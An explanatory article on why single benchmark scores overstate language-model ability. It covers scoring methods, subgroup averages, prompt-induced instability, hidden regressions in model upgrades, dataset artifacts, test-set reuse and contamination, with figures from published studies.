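# Why a single benchmark score overestimates what a language model can do, and how robustness test suites try to correct it

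## How a language model gets a single score

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers and researchers compare models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with agreed correct answers and a rule for scoring. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. A model can get 90% on a reading test and still fail on most of the long texts, or on the same questions when they are reworded, but people tend to conclude from the score that it can read. Two research groups have published software for finding such failures. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) alters test items in many ways, and *EXPLAINABOARD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) sorts a system's answers into groups and scores each group.

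*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides each benchmark into a phenomenon that the designers care about, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns the responses into a score. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one. The score measures performance on the task, but people use it to make claims about the phenomenon.

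### From one question to a percentage

MMLU is the easiest benchmark for seeing how answers to individual questions become a single score. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), taking the questions from practice exams and similar free sources. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 14,079 questions in the test set. Researchers still use it in much the same form. For example, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) draws on the question-by-question results of 4,272 models.

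One high-school mathematics item uses invented units. Four daps are worth seven yaps, five yaps are worth three baps, and the model must find how many daps 42 baps are worth. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The correct answer is 40, because 42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps. The evaluator's script wraps the item in a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions as demonstrations, the new question with its options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The script compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

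Next comes the comparison with the gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct for the item, here C. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The script does this for every item, and the mean of the ones and zeros is the accuracy:

accuracy = number of items answered correctly / number of items

The score doesn't record how confident the model was in its answer. A model that gave C a probability of 0.97 and a model that gave it 0.28, just ahead of the other three letters, both earn 1. A plain average over items also gives more weight to subjects with more items. After data cleaning, the MMLU subjects in the 2026 analysis range from 91 to 1,534 items, so the largest subject counts about seventeen times as much as the smallest. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%.

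Other benchmarks let the model write freely and then extract the final answer from its text. Most benchmarks still compare the model's answer with a stored one. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used another language model as a judge. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although small tests are noisy. On a subject with 100 questions, an observed score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 88%.

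The gold labels can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every item on which at least one leading model was marked wrong. One arithmetic item lists 14 bags of cookies, 28 cookies and 86 candies, and asks for the number of bags. Its gold label was 2, so a model that answers 14 loses the point. In GSM8K and three other sets, the share of faulty items exceeded the share of errors that developers reported for leading models. Newer tests also contain faulty items. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Faulty labels mostly push a score down. They also make it easy to dismiss the last few per cent of errors as noise, although Vendrow and colleagues found real failures among them.

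### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy gives every item equal weight, which causes problems when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 100 restaurant reviews, with gold labels of positive (80 reviews), neutral (10) and negative (10). Model A answers "positive" every time, regardless of the text. Model B bases its answers on the text and correctly labels 64 positive, 8 neutral and 8 negative reviews. It labels 8 of the remaining positive reviews neutral and 8 negative, and labels the other 4 reviews positive. Both models have an accuracy of 80%.

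To tell them apart, evaluators look at each class separately. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are right. Recall is the share of the items in that class that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (predicted + gold)

Here "correct" is the number of correct predictions of the class, "predicted" is the number of all predictions of the class, and "gold" is the number of items labeled with it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with 10 items counts as much as a class with 80.

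| Class | Gold items | A: predicted / correct | A: F1 | B: predicted / correct | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 80 | 100 / 80 | 0.89 | 68 / 64 | 0.86 |
| neutral | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0.00 | 16 / 8 | 0.62 |
| negative | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0.00 | 16 / 8 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | | | 80% | | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | | | 0.30 | | 0.70 |

Nobody can tell whether an accuracy of 0.7 is good or bad without a baseline, such as the accuracy the simplest strategy would get on the same test set. *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction* (2019), which reports on a competition in translating pronouns, makes this point.

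The name macro-F1 is used for two different formulas, the one above and the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Opitz and Burst, in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019), showed that the choice of formula can change which of two systems ranks higher, and they recommend the one used here. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, observes that any single number drawn from the full table of predicted labels against gold labels must lose information. For example, macro-F1 exposes Model A's weakness, but it would not reveal that a model fails on every review over 300 words.

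### Five kinds of task

Much of the evidence on robustness comes from a handful of tasks.

- Named entity recognition: the model marks the names in a sentence and says what kind of thing each one is. In "Bolton lost at home to Leeds", both names are organisations, because they stand for football clubs, although both are also towns. The usual score is F1 over the marked names.
- Natural language inference: the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A nurse is pushing a bed down the corridor" contradicts "The corridor is empty".
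- Aspect-based sentiment analysis: the model judges the opinion about one named thing. In "The soup was superb but the waiter ignored us", the gold label is positive for the soup and negative for the waiter.
- Reading comprehension: the model answers a question from a passage. Given a paragraph about a bridge and the question when it opened, the gold label is the year in the text. Some sets, such as SQuAD2.0, add questions that the passage cannot answer, and the right response is to say so.
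- Multiple-choice knowledge questions: the daps and baps of MMLU are one example, though most items ask about law, medicine, history and the like.

### Leaderboards, and the move to general models

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on one or more benchmarks. It lets separate groups compare their work under the same rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but argue that the prestige of a high rank draws effort towards raising the score and away from understanding a system's strengths and weaknesses. Rankings also change fast. GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, appeared in 2018, and within a year the top models had passed the human score. Models passed the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time.

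Until about 2021, most systems on these leaderboards were built for a single task. A team took a model such as Google's BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text, and trained it further on examples of one task. This step, called fine-tuning, produced separate systems for sentiment, named entities, and so on. GPT-3 popularized a different procedure, in which the evaluator leaves the model unchanged and puts the task in the prompt, with a few solved examples or none.

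Prompting made broad comparison possible, but it also made scores depend on how the test was run. On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) report cases where the same model's score on the same task ranged from 30% to 80% depending on details of the prompt. They also found that developers had tested the prominent models of the time on very different tasks. On average, a model had results on 17.9% of the study's 16 core scenarios, and two major models had no dataset in common. They raised that average to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

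As models grew, so did the claims made about them. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, contrast a general model with a program that detects a rare disease. The program has a clear purpose, so its designers can choose a metric that fits it. A general model has no single purpose, and one exam question may require memory, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. When the score rises by three points, it is hard to tell which of these abilities improved.

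### Capability, reliability and robustness

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does it in ordinary use. Robustness is how well its performance holds when the input changes in ways that a competent model should handle, such as a typing error or a synonym. A model that can summarise a contract has that capability. If it drops a clause from one in ten contracts, it is not very reliable. If it does so mainly when the request contains a spelling mistake, the weakness is in its robustness.

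Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat robustness as one part of reliability, along with repeatable behaviour, well-judged confidence and limits on the harm that failures do. Accuracy cannot stand in for all of these, because two agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can both have a success rate of 80% but differ in repeatability. One might always succeed on the same eight tasks out of ten and always fail on the other two, while the other succeeds on each task four times out of five, with no way to predict which runs will fail. The paper measures repeatability as the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, so the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36.

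Rabanser and colleagues applied a set of such measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose markedly over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little. They used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and reliability improved more on one than on the other, so the size of the gap may well depend on the task. The gap fits the way researchers use benchmarks. According to Vendrow and colleagues, models typically score below 50% on a benchmark at first, and researchers lose interest once scores level off around 90 to 95%. This is a sensible way to track capability, but it gives developers little reason to fix the remaining errors, even though a model that gets one easy question in twenty wrong is a poor choice for tasks such as reading prescriptions.

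A score overestimates a model when people draw a claim from it that the model's behaviour does not bear out, although the score may be correct for the items tested. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that the inference drawn from a test score needs validating more than the test itself, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his principle to the scoring of machine-written text. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities. Even a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models and found that scores on benchmarks with the same capability label correlated no more closely than scores on benchmarks with different labels.

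Three inferences from a score matter most here, and each can be wrong while the others are right. One is that the score on the whole test set also holds for particular groups of input. If a model gets 90% over all reviews, a user may expect about 90% on long reviews too, but a model can average 90% and still do poorly on a few groups.

Another runs from the wording in the test to other wordings. Jo and Wilson give it a simple form. The traditional theory of testing treats the observed result on item i as a true score plus random error, and the errors cancel over many items. For language models they add a term:

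observed result = true score + s(wording) + random error

The term s(wording) is the shift that a particular phrasing causes. These shifts would also tend to cancel if test writers drew each phrasing at random from all the natural ways of asking a question. In practice, each question appears in one hand-written version, so the shift stays in the score and nobody can separate it from ability.

The last inference is from a model's performance on the test to its performance in actual use. Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation often differ between a test and a product. The tasks often differ too, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't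 allow calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen so that a student can handle them on paper, so a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles the numbers in company accounts.

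## What an average over test items leaves out

### Weak groups

The accuracy on a whole test set is a weighted average of the accuracies on its parts. Suppose the items fall into k groups, where group i holds a share wᵢ of all items and the model answers a share aᵢ of them correctly. Then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

The shares wᵢ add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the group accuracies. Many different sets of accuracies give the same score, so readers can't work out the accuracy for each group from the score alone.

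Suppose a test has 900 common items and 100 rare ones. Model C gets 95% of the common items right and 40% of the rare ones, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. Model D gets 89% of both right and scores 89%. A leaderboard would rank Model C first, although it fails on most rare items. The better choice depends on the user's mix of inputs. Model C's accuracy falls below Model D's once rare inputs make up more than about 11% of the total. If the rare items are questions in a regional dialect, then on a helpline where half the callers speak that dialect, Model C would be right 67.5% of the time and Model D 89%.

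HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half of which test reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of language models, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The overall lead of Opus 5.5 is therefore no reason to prefer it for reasoning.

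Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark. They call it Harmony, and it runs from 0 to 1. ExplainaBoard sorts items by properties that people choose, such as length, but here the groups come from the model under test. Two questions count as similar if the model's probabilities for the next piece of text are similar on both, and a clustering algorithm then divides the benchmark into between 2 and 20 groups. The rest is a calculation in three steps:

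Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here μ is the overall accuracy, and b is a scale that depends on how far apart the group accuracies are. Kᵢ is close to 1 for a group whose accuracy is near the overall accuracy and shrinks towards 0 as the gap between them grows. The last line is an entropy, a measure of spread that equals 1 when every group has the same p and 0 when one group has all of it.

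With the common and rare items as the two groups, Model C has a Harmony of 0.17 and Model D has 0.47. Model D performs equally well on both groups but scores below 1 because the groups differ in size. Since b grows with the gap between the groups, a model with 90% on the common items and 85% on the rare ones would get the same 0.17 as Model C. Two groups of equal size always get 1, because both are equally far from the mean. The halves of HLE-Diamond would therefore count as perfectly harmonious at 78% and 58%. Harmony can help identify benchmarks that need a closer look, but it can't replace the group accuracies.

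Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied Harmony to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs physics, chemistry and geography in the score. As a check, they removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark's questions, choosing ones that were very similar to others and removing a larger share where Harmony was low. Accuracy barely changed on the benchmarks with high Harmony. On those with low Harmony the change was statistically significant, so the original scores had depended partly on how many similar questions the designers happened to include.

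Harmony rose with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in Qwen and Llama, so larger models were not reliably more even. In two OLMo 2 models, harmony dipped early in training and then rose steadily, while accuracy improved only slightly. A model's weak groups can therefore catch up with little change in its overall accuracy.

### Changes that cancel out

An average can also stand still while the answers under it change. Suppose a developer rewords the prompt or installs a new version of a model, and then repeats a test of 1,000 questions. Sixty answers turn from right to wrong, and sixty others turn from wrong to right:

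change in accuracy = (60 − 60) / 1,000 = 0

share of items changed = (60 + 60) / 1,000 = 12%

If a model scores 90% on a 1,000-item test both before and after an update, up to 20% of the items could still have changed, since all 100 wrong answers could become right while 100 right ones become wrong. A user who relied on the answers that became wrong is worse off, even if the model improved on other items.

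Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting nonsense in front of benchmark questions. Each nonsense text was about 10,000 tokens of random strings, each three to eight letters long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, and SimpleQA Verified (questions with short factual answers). Because models answer with some randomness, they asked each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts. The difference between the two success rates is the change for that question.

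They then computed two figures. Instability is the average size of the change over all questions, whether a gain or a loss. The worst-tail fall is the average loss over the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Chance alone would make both figures positive, because absolute values never cancel and some questions always come out worst. To correct for chance, the researchers simulated the experiment using only answers given without nonsense, and subtracted the simulated figures from the measured ones.

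| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA-Diamond | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA-Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA-Diamond | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

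The clearest case is GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change while its success rate on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Gains and losses on individual questions do not always cancel completely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, gained 8.5 points on GPQA-Diamond from text unrelated to the questions.

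A tester can't avoid the problem by removing fragile questions beforehand, because different questions were fragile for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes in results averaged 0.00. Results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than results on clear ones. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted the size of the change but barely predicted its direction.

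These figures probably overstate what most users would see, because the researchers switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. When they told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro dropped from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail fall shrank from 19.7 to 6.4. Random letters are also unusual in a prompt, but ordinary web pages and earlier questions from the same benchmark had similar effects on GPT-5.4, and as few as ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

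New versions of a model cause the same kind of hidden change. Companies that build products on a commercial model have to switch when its developer retires it, and they often choose the replacement by comparing benchmark scores. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 items, running each item 50 times on each model. The items were 500 knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. An item counted as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

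| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on all three averages, but it did reliably worse on 56 of the 900 items and reliably better on 92. A company that looked only at the averages would have missed the declines and approved the upgrade. When Xu and Wu randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, almost no items showed a reliable change, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences.

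Comparing individual answers does not help much if each model answers only once. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable losses across three upgrades, counting a direct switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol as the third. When they drew one answer per item and model at random, only 87 of these losses appeared as a change from right to wrong, while 105 showed no change and 10 looked like improvements.

The percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that a model gets right on some tries and wrong on others, and rejected MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond for having too few such items. Results have less room to change on work that both versions almost always get right.

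### Several qualities in one number

Part of the loss on IFBench came more from small formatting differences than from misunderstanding instructions. The benchmark has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that tolerates such differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict rule but only 0.04 points below it under the loose one. The strict score measures both whether a model does what the prompt asks and whether it gets the format exactly right. A program that reads the output needs both, but a human reader may not care about a stray line break.

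An index built from several benchmarks averages over far more than a single benchmark does. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 on the index, 12 points behind the leader, but it had the highest score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

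The general category includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may say that it doesn't know. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test, a model scored only on accuracy loses nothing by guessing, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. The company therefore also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

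Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at the same setting was 59%. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for the older Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since overtaken Carbon on the index, although it guesses about five times as often when it lacks the right answer.

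The index can hide how often a model guesses because avoiding guesses carries little weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the index and the avoidance of guessing 5%. If GPT-6.2 Astra stopped guessing and nothing else changed, its index score would rise by 0.05 × 59, or about 3 points, which is less than its 5-point lead over its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a large drop in the hallucination rate, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be worth only about 2 points at these weights.

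A model's overall index can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released with GPT-6.2 Astra, gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index but lost 3 on the company's separate index for coding. That loss came mainly from a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, where the new version more often left out key facts.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) borrows the economists' notion of utility, the benefit that a buyer gets from a product, and treats both the leaderboard and the people who use models as buyers. The leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, even one that leaves the ranking unchanged, and they are worse off when a model is slow or expensive, breaks down on unfamiliar input, or serves one group of people badly. In one of the paper's examples, a simple word-counting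 model gets 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. A small, fast model with 85% would suit many people but would not top the leaderboard.

Because users want different things, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask leaderboards to publish size, speed and energy use rather than proposing a better formula. They also suggest reporting performance on the worst-off group. Each user could then apply their own weights, and even a small weight can change the ranking. In the October figures, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50. If a user adds avoidance of guessing as a component, on which Opus 5.5 gets 50 and Argon 96, Argon comes out ahead once that component has more than about 15% of the total weight.

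Artificial Analysis now meets part of this demand by publishing the cost of running its tests, though its index still doesn't factor in price. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index at $10.04 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

### The case for a single number

Someone choosing among fifty models needs a way to rank them. A table with twenty group scores per model doesn't provide one, because hardly any model will be better than another in every column. In October 2026, six different models held the top places on the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index. Anyone who picks a model from such a table is weighting the columns, and a published average at least makes the weights visible. Artificial Analysis concedes that its index may not apply to every use, but considers it the most useful single comparison available.

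A single score also requires fewer answers from each model. Xu and Wu collected 135,000 answers from three models. An ordinary comparison on the same 900 items would have needed 2,700. Zhang and colleagues needed 40 answers to each question from each model. A large developer can collect this many for a major release, but a small company that wants to try ten models on its own data may not be able to.

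The average score also gives some information about tests it doesn't include, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance in results from 156 models on ten benchmarks. Kearns cites earlier studies in which the correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.56 and 0.73.

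Even with a correlation of 0.73, one benchmark accounts for only about half of the variance in another. A large collection of models also includes both strong and weak ones, which raises the correlations because the strong models do better on nearly every benchmark. The correlations are therefore less helpful for choosing between two models near the top. They also may not hold in other settings. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of what drives the scores of multilingual models, found that strength in mathematics, commonsense questions and working out what a pronoun refers to did not go together. It calls a single score for multilingual reasoning misleading and recommends reporting each benchmark separately.

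The best argument for the average is that scores on small groups of items are less precise. With 1,000 items, Model C's 89.5% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, while its 40% on the 100 rare items has a margin of almost 10. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy in Xu and Wu's data rose by 24 points on the six law questions and fell by 27.5 points on the four military science questions, but rose by 0.6 points on the 180 science questions. Splitting a test into many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, an average of one group will look unusual by chance.

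Even so, the test does not support ranking Model C above Model D. Model C's overall lead of half a point is well within the margin of error, while its 49-point deficit on the rare items is far too large to be chance. A small group of items is enough to detect a gap of that size, but measuring a score precisely takes more data. To estimate Model C's 40% on the rare items to within 3 points, a tester would need about 1,000 of them, ten times as many as the test contains.

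## Why accuracy on a familiar test set runs high

Adding test items makes a score more precise, but the score can still be too high whichever items are used. The items may contain accidental clues to the answers. Developers may have picked the model because it did well on these items, or its training data may have included the answers. The software that runs the test also affects the score, sometimes more than any of these other factors.

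### Clues in the data

Benchmark designers often collect one large set of items and hold out part of it for testing. Any accidental pattern in how people wrote the items then ends up in both parts. A model can score well by learning that pattern instead of the task, which researchers call shortcut learning.

The best-known case comes from SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers fell into habits, such as saying that nobody was there when they needed a false sentence. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. The label describes how a sentence relates to the caption, so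 a program that never sees the caption should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which gets 34%. The classifier got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied set. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to a contradiction, while "outdoors" and "animal" pointed to an implication.

The researchers then tested stronger models on only the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got wrong. One of the best models at the time scored 86.5% on the whole test set but 72.7% on these items. Some of the drop may have occurred because these items were harder for other reasons.

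A hypothesis-only result proves that a clue exists, but a model that reads both sentences need not rely on it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested directly whether models rely on a shortcut. They suspected that models had learned the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its own words. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit this rule and only 261 went against it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the judge". BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84% on that benchmark. On HANS, it was almost always right where the rule worked but less than 20% of the time where the rule failed, when guessing would get 50%.

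In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS pairs with the subject and object swapped, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, so the benchmark score gave almost no indication of which copies had learned the crude rule.

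Prompted models can also get answers right without doing the whole task. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Models may sometimes do this by reasoning from the options to what the question must have been, but the benchmark counts the result as knowledge of the subject.

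Altering the inputs exposes a shortcut only if the change breaks the link between the clue and the label. A typing error in the first sentence of an SNLI item leaves the clue "nobody" in the second, so a classifier that uses only the second sentence would still score 67%. Swapping subject and object in HANS breaks the link, but McCoy and colleagues had to suspect the shortcut before they could write the test.

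### Choosing models by their test score

A test set gives a fair estimate for a model that its developers chose without looking at the test. If they try many versions and keep the one with the highest score, they also select for luck. Suppose that m versions have the same true accuracy p and make independent errors on n items. Then

expected best score ≈ p + z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z grows slowly with m and is about 2.5 for 100 versions. With a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 items, the best of 100 equal versions will score about 83.2%. With 10,000 items it will score about 81%.

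Developers can inflate a score further if they use the test set to build the model as well as to choose it. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise. The analyst kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the test data, and built a classifier from the best 500. It scored about 63% on the test data but only 50%, the level of chance, on fresh data. Gui and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to trust repeated evaluation on one test set.

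In practice the effect has often been small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the pattern doesn't fit the damage that Dwork and colleagues warned of. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the fall, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old images went with more than a point on the new ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

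Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to reused test data in more than a hundred Kaggle contests, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Entrants see their score on one part of the test data each time they submit, but the final ranking uses a separate, hidden part. The two scores agreed closely in most contests. One likely reason is that real models tend to miss the same items, so testing 100 versions doesn't give 100 independent chances of a lucky score.

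Evidence from language tasks is similar. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new questions for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages. Models did about as well on new Wikipedia passages as on the original test. On Amazon product reviews, their F1 fell by 17.4 points on average. Reusing the original test had therefore done little to inflate scores, but those scores still didn't carry over to another kind of text.

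These studies cover models trained for one task. They don't show what happens when a company chooses its training data with a particular benchmark in mind. Doing so could raise the score much more than luck does.

Altering the test items is a poor way to check for this cause, because if accuracy falls, the tester can't tell whether the old score was lucky or the alteration made the items harder. New items from the same source are a better check, provided they are about as hard as the old ones.

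### Test items seen in training

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can rarely search the training data, so they usually check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on familiar items with its accuracy on new ones.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems matched in difficulty to those in the GSM8K benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization contributed. The correlation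 was moderate, so memorization probably wasn't the only cause.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on these variants than on the originals. Another version added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65 points. That larger fall is weak evidence of contamination, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could also be misled by an irrelevant clause.

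In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of questions from four benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini rephrase the questions and discarded versions that failed automatic checks for equal meaning. On GSM8K, average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower than on the original for all 13 models. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell for some models and rose for others.

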